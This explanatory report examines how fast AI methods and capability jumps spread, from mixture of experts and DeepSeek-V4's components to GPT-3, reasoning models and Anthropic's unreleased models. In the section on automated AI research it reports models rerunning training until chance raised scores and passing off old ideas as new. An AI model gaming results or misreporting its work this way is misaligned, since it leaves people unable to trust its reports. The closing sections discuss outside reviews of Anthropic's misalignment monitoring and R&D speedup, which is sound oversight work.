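In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a version with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them, or about 3%, for each piece of text.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) cites "Adaptive mixtures of local experts", which Robert Jacobs and colleagues published in 1991. They wanted small networks to specialize in different parts of a problem, and saving computation was not their main aim. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used only a few experts at a time and beat the best language and translation models with less computation. Google kept working on the method, but most other developers of large open-weight models did not adopt it until about 2025, 34 years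 after the 1991 paper and eight years after Google's demonstration. Companies that keep their designs secret may have switched earlier.

The 2017 paper was well known, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the eight-year delay. The method is difficult to run. The router tends to overuse a few experts, and experts on different chips have to exchange data constantly. DeepSeek still had sudden jumps in error during training, which it traced to the mixture-of-experts layers. One remedy, choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the weights, made training about 20% slower while in use. A developer without the engineers to solve such problems could reasonably have preferred a less efficient model that trained smoothly.

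### Diffusion models and scaling laws

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Developers add noise to training images in small steps until only noise is left, and train a network to undo each step. The network can then start from pure noise and produce a new image. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed this method in 2015, but most image-generation researchers were working on generative adversarial networks (GANs). GANs made sharper images and needed only a single pass through the network, while a diffusion model could need a thousand.

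In 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues simplified the training of diffusion models and produced excellent small images. OpenAI researchers showed in 2021 that diffusion models could beat GANs on ImageNet, and by the end of 2022 the best-known image generators used them. Adoption therefore came seven years after the idea and one year after the 2021 demonstration. Computing power was not the main obstacle to the 2020 result, since Ho's team trained one of its models in about 11 hours on hardware comparable to eight graphics chips. A well-equipped university lab could have done that two or three years earlier if anyone had known the right settings.

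Scaling laws are a tool for planning models, so their value was harder to see. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu found that error fell predictably as they added training data, in translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, found similar patterns as they increased model size and training compute. GPT-3 soon showed how useful such forecasts could be to a company, and by 2022 most developers of very large models were using scaling laws to plan them.

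The wait was five years from the Baidu paper and two from the demonstration. Few people could have used the result in 2017, because a forecast of how a model will perform with a thousand times the compute is little use to a researcher who can't afford that much compute. The idea also predated the Baidu paper, since a team at Bell Labs had fitted similar curves to small classifiers in 1993.

### The parts of a current model

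These six histories are famous partly because the waits were long. Their median lag, counted from when each idea first appeared, is 19 years, but that reflects how people choose stories more than how AI researchers adopt methods. A fairer sample is every component of one successful model, including those that spread uneventfully.

The table does this for DeepSeek-V4. It includes the main methods that DeepSeek names or carries over from its earlier models and that most developers of language models have used. It leaves out chip-level software and general mathematical tools, such as a 1967 procedure for rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. Counting those as neglected AI methods would add decades to the measured delays, even though nobody in AI had a use for them during that time.

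| Component | Idea | Demonstration | Adoption | Years from idea | Years from demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear unit (a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs) | 1969 | 2011 | 2013 | 44 | 2 |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 1988 | 18 | 2 |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2025 | 34 | 8 |
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into common fragments) | 1994 | 2015 | 2017 | 23 | 2 |
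| Distillation (trains one model to imitate another) | 2006 | 2015 | 2019 | 13 | 4 |
| Adam (gives each weight its own step size) | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2 | 2 |
| Residual connections (add a layer's input to its output) | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 | 1 | 1 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2017 | 2024 | 2025 | 8 | 1 |
| RMSNorm (keeps numbers in a stable range) | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 | 4 | 4 |
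| Multi-query attention (saves memory when a model writes) | 2019 | 2019 | 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| SwiGLU (a newer type of neuron) | 2020 | 2020 | 2023 | 3 | 3 |
| Rotary embeddings (represent word order) | 2021 | 2021 | 2023 | 2 | 2 |
| **Median** | | | | **4** | **2** |

The median time to adoption was four years from the idea and two years from the demonstration. If every adoption date in the table were a year too early, the median time from demonstration to adoption would be three years. About three-quarters of the total time between idea and adoption passed before the demonstrations.

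The methods that were adopted quickly were easy to try. A researcher could switch to Adam by changing a line or two of code and see within hours whether training improved. Residual connections need only an extra addition, and a network that used them won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers was fast by only one of the two measures. Researchers had already used it in 2017 to reward a model for writing database queries that returned the right result, but it attracted wide attention only after OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and a detailed description of how it was trained, and rival developers were using the method within the year.

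RMSNorm and SwiGLU took longer to spread than residual connections, although both were just as easy to try. They make a model only slightly better, so nobody fell far behind by ignoring them. Their slow adoption is therefore poor evidence of how researchers would treat a decisive advance.

Two biases make the lags in the table look short. A method from 2019 can't have waited more than seven years by 2026, so the recent rows can't show lags as long as those in the old rows. And DeepSeek could use only methods that somebody had already made to work, so the table can't include good ideas that nobody has yet shown to work.

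DeepSeek-V4 also contains methods too new to have an adoption date. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites a 2024 blog post as the source of Muon, an alternative to Adam. Within two years DeepSeek was using Muon for most of its new model. Competitors also adopt each other's methods. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that in November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot rebuilt 24 of the 93 layers of its Kimi model around a form of attention that DeepSeek had introduced the year before.

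### Who had the idea first?

Several of the dates given for when these ideas first appeared are disputed, and the most detailed histories come from Schmidhuber, who is a party to the dispute. In 2020 he objected to a prize that credited Hinton with inventing backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's reply, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Hinton said that Rumelhart had reinvented it long after people in other fields, and described his own contribution as showing clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations. Schmidhuber and Hinton disagree about credit but hardly at all about dates. Griewank, who has no stake in the dispute, confirms that Linnainmaa's thesis contains the method, though he places Ostrowski's use of it about five years earlier.

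Schmidhuber also traces the Transformer, residual connections and distillation to his group's work in 1991. *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article that akmaier wrote with help from AI, accepts much of this but argues that having an idea in a technical report is different from making it work at scale. Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed in 2021 that the 1991 system mathematically matches a simplified version of the Transformer. The 2017 Transformer added a particular combination of parts and training settings that made it work on real text and suited the available chips. akmaier grants that Schmidhuber's group could not have afforded the necessary experiments in 1991.

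Using Schmidhuber's dates for those three methods raises the median wait between idea and adoption from four years to 18, while the median wait between demonstration and adoption stays at two. Anyone who quotes a typical delay "from invention" is therefore taking a side in the dispute, perhaps unknowingly. There is also no natural point at which to stop looking for earlier origins. Liu finds residual connections in a figure in Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on early neural networks, and traces the calculus behind backpropagation to a 1676 manuscript by Leibniz.

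### Why the waits were long

A lack of compute or data is the best-supported cause of the delays. It explains most of the delay for convolutional networks, much of it for LSTMs, and probably the wait for reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which needs a model that already gets some answers right. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on interviews, argues that deep learning took over because it benefited most from large datasets and better computers, not because of any major intellectual advance.

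Discouraging theory did more to delay backpropagation. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book showing how little a network with a single layer of weights could recognize. Extra layers removed those limits, but nobody in AI had a good way to train them. By the 1980s AI textbooks no longer mentioned neural networks, according to Communications of the ACM. Other warnings were wrong. When Terrence Sejnowski trained a network with 18,629 weights to read text aloud in the mid-1980s, people told him that was too many weights for it to learn anything general. It worked so well that it appeared on television. The fear that training would get stuck in local minima also proved exaggerated for large networks, though it took big experiments to show this.

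Lost funding and reputation made such mistakes harder to correct. Between 1976 and 1986, Hinton moved among four institutions looking for a place to study neural networks. After enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the late 1980s, grants became scarcer, leaving fewer openings for graduate students, and attendance at AI conferences fell until about 1999. But the collapse mainly discredited systems built from hand-written rules, and according to Communications of the ACM, it made room for other approaches. A student who entered computer science in the mid-1990s could find neural networks new and exciting, while older colleagues remembered them as a failure. Interest faded again soon afterward, and neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

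Poor results from bad settings are harder to count, because people seldom publish the experiments that made them give up. Diffusion models are the clearest case of a little-used method becoming a leading one because of a better recipe rather than a new kind of computer. Hinton's first test of backpropagation was a similar case, except that the program was working and he had misread it.

Publishing an idea in one field causes a real delay in another only if somebody there already needs it. People looking for exactly the method of backpropagation missed it because it was published in another field. This problem affected byte-pair encoding less. A programmer published it in 1994 as a way to compress files, translation systems that could use it came about two decades later, and researchers adapted it soon after those systems appeared.

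### What the dates say about the three views

Five components in the table were adopted more than ten years after they were first proposed. Mixture of experts, byte-pair encoding and distillation were of little use for language models until those models existed or became large, which fits the view that neglected methods were not yet useful. Backpropagation and the rectified linear unit fit the view that good methods can be overlooked, because neither needed special hardware. The rectified linear unit is also simpler to compute than the neurons it replaced, although its advantage is greatest in deep networks, which few people were training at the time.

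Backpropagation is the best historical support for Byrnes's view. Clever people examined an important method and dismissed it, and then one person got it working in a weekend. The later history supports him less, because researchers had plenty of time to notice what the method could do as it improved. The new networks could read text aloud or recognize digits a quarter of a century before they became the dominant approach in computer vision.

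The adoption dates support a weaker form of Christiano's expectation that competitors will quickly copy a proven success. Of the 13 components, the field adopted eight within two years of their demonstrations and 12 within four. Researchers can notice an advance much sooner than they adopt it, as the reaction to AlexNet showed, but dates recorded only by year can't confirm that they usually notice within months.

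Three cases come closest to a field ignoring a clear success that it already had the computers to copy: convolutional networks after the check-reading machines, LSTMs after 2009, and mixture of experts after 2017. The convolutional networks' success did not carry over to harder problems, LSTMs had a rival neural network that was also improving fast, and mixture of experts was difficult to engineer. Those are good reasons for some delay, though probably not for all of it. A decisive advance with the same drawbacks could plausibly take five to ten years to spread after its first demonstration, even if specialists knew about it from the start.

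## How fast AI researchers take up a new method now

The adoption dates for the components of DeepSeek-V4 were judgments, accurate to a year or two at best. Paper abstracts can date adoption more precisely, because researchers usually mention what kind of model they used. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues used abstracts to track the shifts from recurrent networks to Transformers in language research and from hand-designed image features to convolutional networks in computer vision.

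### Reading adoption from abstracts

The team collected 39,116 language papers from 2013 to 2022 and 35,265 vision papers from 2010 to 2019, then used keywords to pick out those on the affected topics. A cheap language model read each title and abstract and recorded what kind of model the paper used, whether its method assumed the old approach, whether it disputed that approach, and whether it reported problems with it. To limit hindsight, the team told the model not to use outside knowledge and to quote the words behind its judgments. As a check, two people labeled about 100 language abstracts, and the automated labels matched the final human labels on 88% of the relevant ones.

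| | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on the affected topics | 23,567 | 19,243 |
| Share using the old approach | 43% in 2016, 7% in 2022 | 45% in 2010, 1% in 2019 |
| Share using the new approach | 0% rising to 47% | 0% rising to about 79% |
| Breakthrough | Transformer, second quarter of 2017 | AlexNet, fourth quarter of 2012 |
| First alarm from abstracts | First quarter of 2016 | First quarter of 2013 |
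| Earliest date for a five-year citation index | Second quarter of 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2017 |

Over these periods, the old approach's share of papers halved about every 2.3 years in language and every 1.6 years in vision. The change in language was more recent and, if anything, slower, which doesn't support the idea that researchers now switch faster. But two cases are too few to settle the question, and papers lag behind practice. A student who began a project with an LSTM in 2017 might well have published it in 2019, long after choosing a different method for the next project.

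### Did the alarm detect the Transformer?

The citation index in the comparison measures how far a paper displaces the work it builds on. In its usual form it is

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, b is the number that cite both it and its sources, and c is the number that cite only its sources. If 60 papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 120 cite only the sources, D is 0.2. The index needs five years of later papers, which is why its dates in the table are so late.

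Waiting would not have helped much, because the index stayed close to zero throughout the change in language research. The Transformer paper had no usable score because the database had split its record. The alarm's six-year lead is therefore over a measure that never detected the change. Five of those years are the index's own waiting period, so the alarm preceded the Transformer by a little over a year.

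The alarm goes off when a measure's two-quarter average is, for two quarters in a row, more than two standard deviations above its mean in an earlier baseline period. In language research, only the share of papers that assumed recurrence triggered it, rising from a baseline of about 20% to 62% in early 2016. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues describe this as anticipating the Transformer.

A simpler reading is that the alarm detected the success of recurrent networks. A rise in their share sets it off, and in early 2016 nobody could have known that the share was at its peak. The alarm would also have gone off if recurrent networks had stayed dominant for another 20 years. The two measures that would suggest a challenger, disputes and reported problems, moved in the expected direction but never crossed the threshold.

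Even the date may depend partly on the choice of baseline. The team tried baselines ending in late 2014, mid-2015 and late 2015, and every alarm came between early 2015 and early 2016. One would expect this if the share was climbing steadily and the alarm went off soon after each baseline ended.

In vision, the first measure to cross was the share of papers disputing hand-designed features, one quarter after AlexNet. This is good evidence that specialists can react to a clear demonstration within months, even when the old approach takes years to fade from their papers.

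Anyone running such an alarm today would also have to choose which assumption to watch. When the team asked a model to list assumptions without telling it about recurrence, the recurrence group was only the 11th largest of 16. Both test cases were changes already known to have happened, so they don't show how often the alarm would go off for a trend that came to nothing. However, it did not go off for 7,367 language papers that the change should not have affected.

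### More papers than anyone can read

Researchers have to notice a new method before they can dispute the old one, and attention is scarce in a large field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to work they already know, and that new ideas crowd one another out when they arrive too fast.

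In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. Rankings of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, the correlation between one year's list of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

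Yet the few papers that reach the top of a large field get there quickly. Chu and Evans estimate that a successful paper takes a median of nine years to join the top 0.1% in a field of 1,000 papers a year, and less than one year in a field of 100,000. These estimates come from a line fitted to subjects in 1980, so they are a rough guide to AI at best. If researchers in a crowded field notice a paper either almost at once or not at all, the average wait among successful papers will look short no matter how many good papers they miss.

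*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021) found that field size still had an effect after allowing for the passage of time, but it could not rule out other causes. A blog post about the study calls the argument very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a single researcher or small laboratory can test, such as deep learning. That exception covers methods like Adam, which took minutes to try, but not a method whose advantage appears only in very large training runs.

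Some figures may also make uptake look faster than it was. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, the quickest paper in the general AI category took 59 days to reach 25 citations. It described random erasing, which blanks out parts of training images and is very easy to try. The study dates the paper to 2020, but a preprint was posted in 2017. The 59 days presumably run from the conference version, by which time many researchers had known about the method for more than two years.

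### What reviewers can recognize

Conferences are supposed to pick out the best of the many new papers. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, tested this by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. Each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. After correcting for strict and lenient reviewers, they estimate from all of the roughly 6,000 scores that half of the variation in scores was personal opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

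Seven years later, they compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22, so reviewers were somewhat better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

The correlation is weak partly because nearly all accepted papers have high scores, which leaves little variation to predict from. The scores were also meant to measure quality rather than impact, but reviewers' separate answers about whether a paper might have a major impact had only a slightly higher correlation, 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgment had the highest correlation, 0.25, perhaps because they were more confident about clearly written papers.

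The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received 9,122 submissions, more than five times as many as in 2014. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, so growth had not obviously made reviewing worse. The committees agreed least about the top papers. One picked 29 for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Coauthors of several papers also disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

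This makes a conference prize, or the lack of one, nearly worthless as a sign of a decisive advance. Still, bad reviews need not cause long delays. If a good paper has an even chance of acceptance at each of the field's three largest conferences, the chance that all three reject it within a year is one in eight. People can usually read the preprint in the meantime. Cortes and Lawrence found that 427 of the rejected papers later appeared at other venues, and another 253 were available online. The 584 they could not find are more worrying. Some had probably changed title or lead author, but discouraged authors may have abandoned others.

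### Fast in one corner, slow in another

Researchers working on neighboring problems can take up the same method years apart. In *Where Does AI Innovation Go?*, Liang, Ning and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,839 papers on AI and music, published from 2015 to April 2026, by task and method. They looked at three recent families of methods: Transformers, diffusion models, and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. For each task, they counted the years between a family's first use anywhere in AI music and its first use on that task.

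The average delay was 0.33 years for generating music, as two of the families were used there in their first year and the third a year later. It was 2.33 years for analyzing and retrieving music, 4.33 for education and 5.00 for health. The health figure leaves out diffusion models, because no health paper had used them by the end of the study.

Liang and colleagues suggest that methods spread first to tasks with large datasets and agreed ways of scoring results. A music generator is easy to train and compare, while a therapy needs patients and long follow-up. They are probably right, but their measure exaggerates the difference. It records when a method is first used on a task, so it depends on a single early paper, and there were only 114 papers on health, about ten a year, against 1,522 on generation. If a tenth of the papers on each task used Transformers, a given year's ten health papers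 would still have a 35% chance of including none. First use can also come long before most people working on a task adopt a method.

The gaps may be wider outside computer science. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) found that the share of papers engaging with AI grew about thirteenfold across 20 fields between 1985 and 2022, to nearly 9%. As AI spread through a field, the field's AI papers became more like computer science papers and less like its other papers. So a method could be common in a field's journals while many researchers in that field are unfamiliar with it.

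Scientists are also slower than AI developers to take up finished systems. According to *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), the number of scientific papers citing a language model peaks about 43 months after its release. The peak comes earlier for newer models, though some of them may not have been out long enough to show a late peak.

### Can AI systems find what researchers miss?

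An AI system could in principle read every paper in the field and pick out the promising ones. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model had to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs of ideas about language processing, a specially trained system chose correctly 29 times. Groups of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction, were right 22 times, no better than a coin toss. The sample is small and the system is far from reliable, but the result suggests that human experts are easy to beat at this task, at least when nobody can run the experiment.

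Predicting what researchers will do next is a different skill from recognizing a neglected advance. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models a topic's past papers and checked their forecasts against later ones. A model that became very good at this would have learned what is about to be popular, so it might rank a neglected method low for the same reasons people do. A better test would take a model trained only on text from before a long-neglected paper gained recognition and check whether the model ranked that paper above related ones.

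Several studies test whether models can invent a method themselves, not just recognize one. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to forget well-known algorithms and then asked the models to reinvent them. The models failed on nearly half. Such forgetting is imperfect, so the models may have remembered some of the algorithms they seemed to reinvent.

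In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) avoided that problem by using SDPO, a post-training method too recent for the models to have seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a good existing method to start from, 3,000 hours of GPU time each, and no internet access. By a generous reading, Sol's best result reached 35% of SDPO's improvement. But Sol's method slowed training, and at equal training times the figure fell to 15%, with most of that improvement coming from existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

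Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and they presented old or useless ideas as new in their write-ups. People would therefore have to check an AI system's list of promising methods, which is much of the work the system was supposed to save.

Two newer models are better evidence about neglect, because they had probably read about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments, so knowing about the method was not enough to get it working or to recognize its value. People have abandoned good methods in much the same way, and Hinton nearly abandoned backpropagation after misreading his first test.

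This was one method in one kind of training, and other experiments have gone better. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that tested large numbers of ideas from language models on real chips and used the results to choose what to try next. It found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard one. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, Fable introduced new ideas, whereas earlier models had mostly shortened the training schedule. In both tasks, a machine could check the score soon after each attempt. A neglected method that needs a large training run, or several months of repair before it beats any other method, gives no such early sign that it works.

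The October result may not hold for long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and said this progress was becoming harder to measure. Public discoveries had shown little of it by August, when METR's note *Q* (2026) compared discovery rates in several areas. Discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply and discovery of mathematical results somewhat, but optimizations, the category that seems closest to new AI methods, showed no dramatic change.

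A group that wants to find neglected methods can give its AI researchers different directions so that they don't all pursue the same popular ideas. Anthropic did this with nine automated researchers looking for better ways to train strong models under the supervision of weak ones. Few organizations can afford to run many such searches at a useful scale, and those that can have little reason to publish what they find. METR warns in its note that labs may already be making discoveries they don't disclose. If so, AI could help a company find an overlooked method sooner without helping researchers elsewhere recognize it.

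## How quickly jumps in model capability were noticed

A new capability should be harder to overlook than a new method, because anyone who can use the model can try it. In the best-documented cases, some users noticed within weeks that a new model could do something new. People who only read about the model often took longer, and those outside the company that developed it could learn little until the company released it or talked about it.

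### GPT-3 on paper and in use

OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that most readers had scoffed at training such a large model for moderate benchmark gains.

One critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, who had used GPT-2 enthusiastically and built a chatbot around it, described GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2" (*GPT-3*, 2020). Earlier Transformers had done so well on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, that researchers had to create a harder set, SuperGLUE. GPT-3 did only fairly well on SuperGLUE, which made it look like a much smaller advance than the earlier models.

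The main dispute was about few-shot learning, in which a user types a few worked examples and the model continues the pattern without further training. Admirers saw this as a new ability that fully appeared only in a very large model. The critic found the scores unimpressive and hard to interpret, and pointed out that GPT-3 also improved with size when it got no examples. Branwen urged people to read the model's writing instead. He argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the paper and its benchmark graphs gave little sense of what working with GPT-3 was like.

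Both sides could be right. GPT-3's average error roughly followed the trend from smaller models, so in that sense it was just a bigger GPT-2. But steady gains can make a model good enough for people to find it useful, and it is hard to tell from a graph of average error when that happens.

Not everyone scoffed. The first review in NeurIPS's file on the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), called it "seminal". In December NeurIPS (2020) gave the paper one of three best-paper awards. By then, Branwen writes, samples of GPT-3's work had been impressing people for months, and researchers were saying they had expected it all along. Influential specialists therefore took about half a year to accept the result.

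The general public took notice only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper. This was partly because access was limited, as OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021. In 2022, Branwen complained that people still judged AI by free translation and video captioning tools that were far worse than the best systems. ChatGPT also ran on a better model than the original GPT-3, so only part of the 30 months was a delay in noticing.

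In a later note, Branwen says that nobody inside or outside OpenAI realized how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page would be. Branwen had predicted in 2022 that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and later called this prediction the essay's most important mistake.

### Abilities that nobody had drawn out

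GPT-3 also had latent capabilities. Researchers found the best-known one by asking the model to write out its working before it answered, which is called step-by-step prompting. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so writing out the steps gives it more computation to use on the problem and a place to keep intermediate results.

In May 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to a recent version of GPT-3. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. They had not changed the model's weights, so it was already able to solve these problems before anyone tried the phrase.

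In July 2020, people playing a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3 noticed that the model did better at arithmetic when a character explained each step. A year and a half later, in January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published systematic tests of step-by-step prompting. Neglect explains only part of the delay, because newer versions of GPT-3 gained far more from the technique than the original did. But the players had shared their discovery openly, and researchers took a long time to adopt it as standard practice.

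A failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt might have worked. Branwen further concluded in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the largest models would gain new capabilities that might stay unknown because so few people could experiment with them. By this reasoning, a model that only a company's staff can use is more likely to have undiscovered abilities than one with millions of users. The staff know more about how to test a model, which makes up for some of the difference.

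### Future dates for things already done

Many AI researchers may fail to keep up even with public results. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. She repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 researchers, 17% of those invited. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the second group gave future dates for three tasks that AI had arguably already done.

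| Task | Year achieved, according to Alexander | Median forecast in 2016 | Median forecast in 2022 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 | The program Pluribus beat professionals, but every player started each hand with the same number of chips, unlike in a tournament |
| Write simple algorithms, such as one that sorts a list, in Python | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 | The full question allowed only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, but models had trained on many finished sorting programs |
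| Group pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020.5 | 2025 | The full question required training on entirely different classes, but leading image models had trained on so much of the web that few classes were new to them |

Poker is the strongest of the three cases. Pluribus had made the news three years before the second survey, and playing "well enough to win" does not require perfection, since an amateur won the tournament's main event in 2003. For the other two tasks, a researcher who read the question literally could reasonably have given a future date.

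Alexander lists five milestones that he says ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey, although the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. He uses them to answer a possible objection that the survey was misleading because people assume that a task on such a list is still undone. The forecasts were even further off under the survey's full definition, which called a task feasible if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Any task that ChatGPT could do in November was therefore already feasible that summer.

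But Alexander's grading is generous in places. One of the five tasks was to answer simple factual questions better than an expert, using answers found on the internet. ChatGPT could not search the internet when it launched, and it often made things up. Alexander is also inconsistent, marking speech transcription and building a 3D model from a video as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in the one for 2022.

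Alexander suspects that many respondents named a number of years that sounded reasonable. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away. If he is right, the answers are weak evidence of which results the researchers had heard of. They still suggest that a typical AI researcher is a poor guide to what AI can do outside their own specialty. Someone who works on robot arms has no particular reason to follow poker programs, but poker specialists surely knew about Pluribus at once.

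### Reasoning models

Competitors reacted much faster to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first public sign was an unconfirmed Reuters report in November 2023 that some OpenAI researchers had written to the company's board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. Few outsiders could tell whether this mattered, since the report gave no test results and computers had been good at arithmetic for decades.

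OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on September 12, 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, while the company's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Such a large gap on a well-known exam made the advance hard to dispute in the way people had disputed GPT-3's.

The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless released a preview of a reasoning model on November 20, ten weeks later, and released R1 on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well as o1 on the same exam. DeepSeek's engineers must have recognized that reasoning models were important well before November, and may have been working on one before they saw o1. The public demonstration at least confirmed that the approach was worth the money.

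The most dramatic public reaction to reasoning models came on January 27, when Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. This was a week after R1's release and more than four months after o1's, long after specialists had seen what such models could do. Investors were mainly responding to the news that a Chinese company could build one cheaply, which they feared would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

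### A jump announced by its developer

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that only selected organizations would get it, to give them time to secure their software first. The public and competing labs learned what the model could do from this announcement, at the same time and without having to discover it themselves, but most of them could not test the model.

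In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Outsiders heard about the jump immediately but needed about two months to establish which part of it was real. Anyone who had planned by the earlier trend also had about seven months less to prepare.

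The public evidence did not show whether Mythos was a single jump or the start of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. That argument was untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models were included, but outsiders could not include them until Anthropic shared their results.

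### What staff see before outsiders

Some cases support the view that a lab's staff notice an advance at once and everyone else notices later. How much later depends partly on how long the lab uses a model before releasing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. When ChatGPT surprised the public in November 2022, OpenAI had already been testing a much better model for about three months.

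In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was an unreleased one it called Model 2, which it judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on unreleased models and on the review a model goes through before staff can use it. But companies rarely publish when most employees first got access to a model, so outsiders can't calculate a typical delay.

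An outside evaluator can learn some of this from a company's private documents. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. They agreed that the risk was probably low but were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

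The METR team that studied the speed of Anthropic's research had much more access. From August 12 to October 29, it examined internal data and interviewed staff. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

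*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August. In the more cautious public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference is small, but only readers of the private version could see how close the company was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says that the July models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

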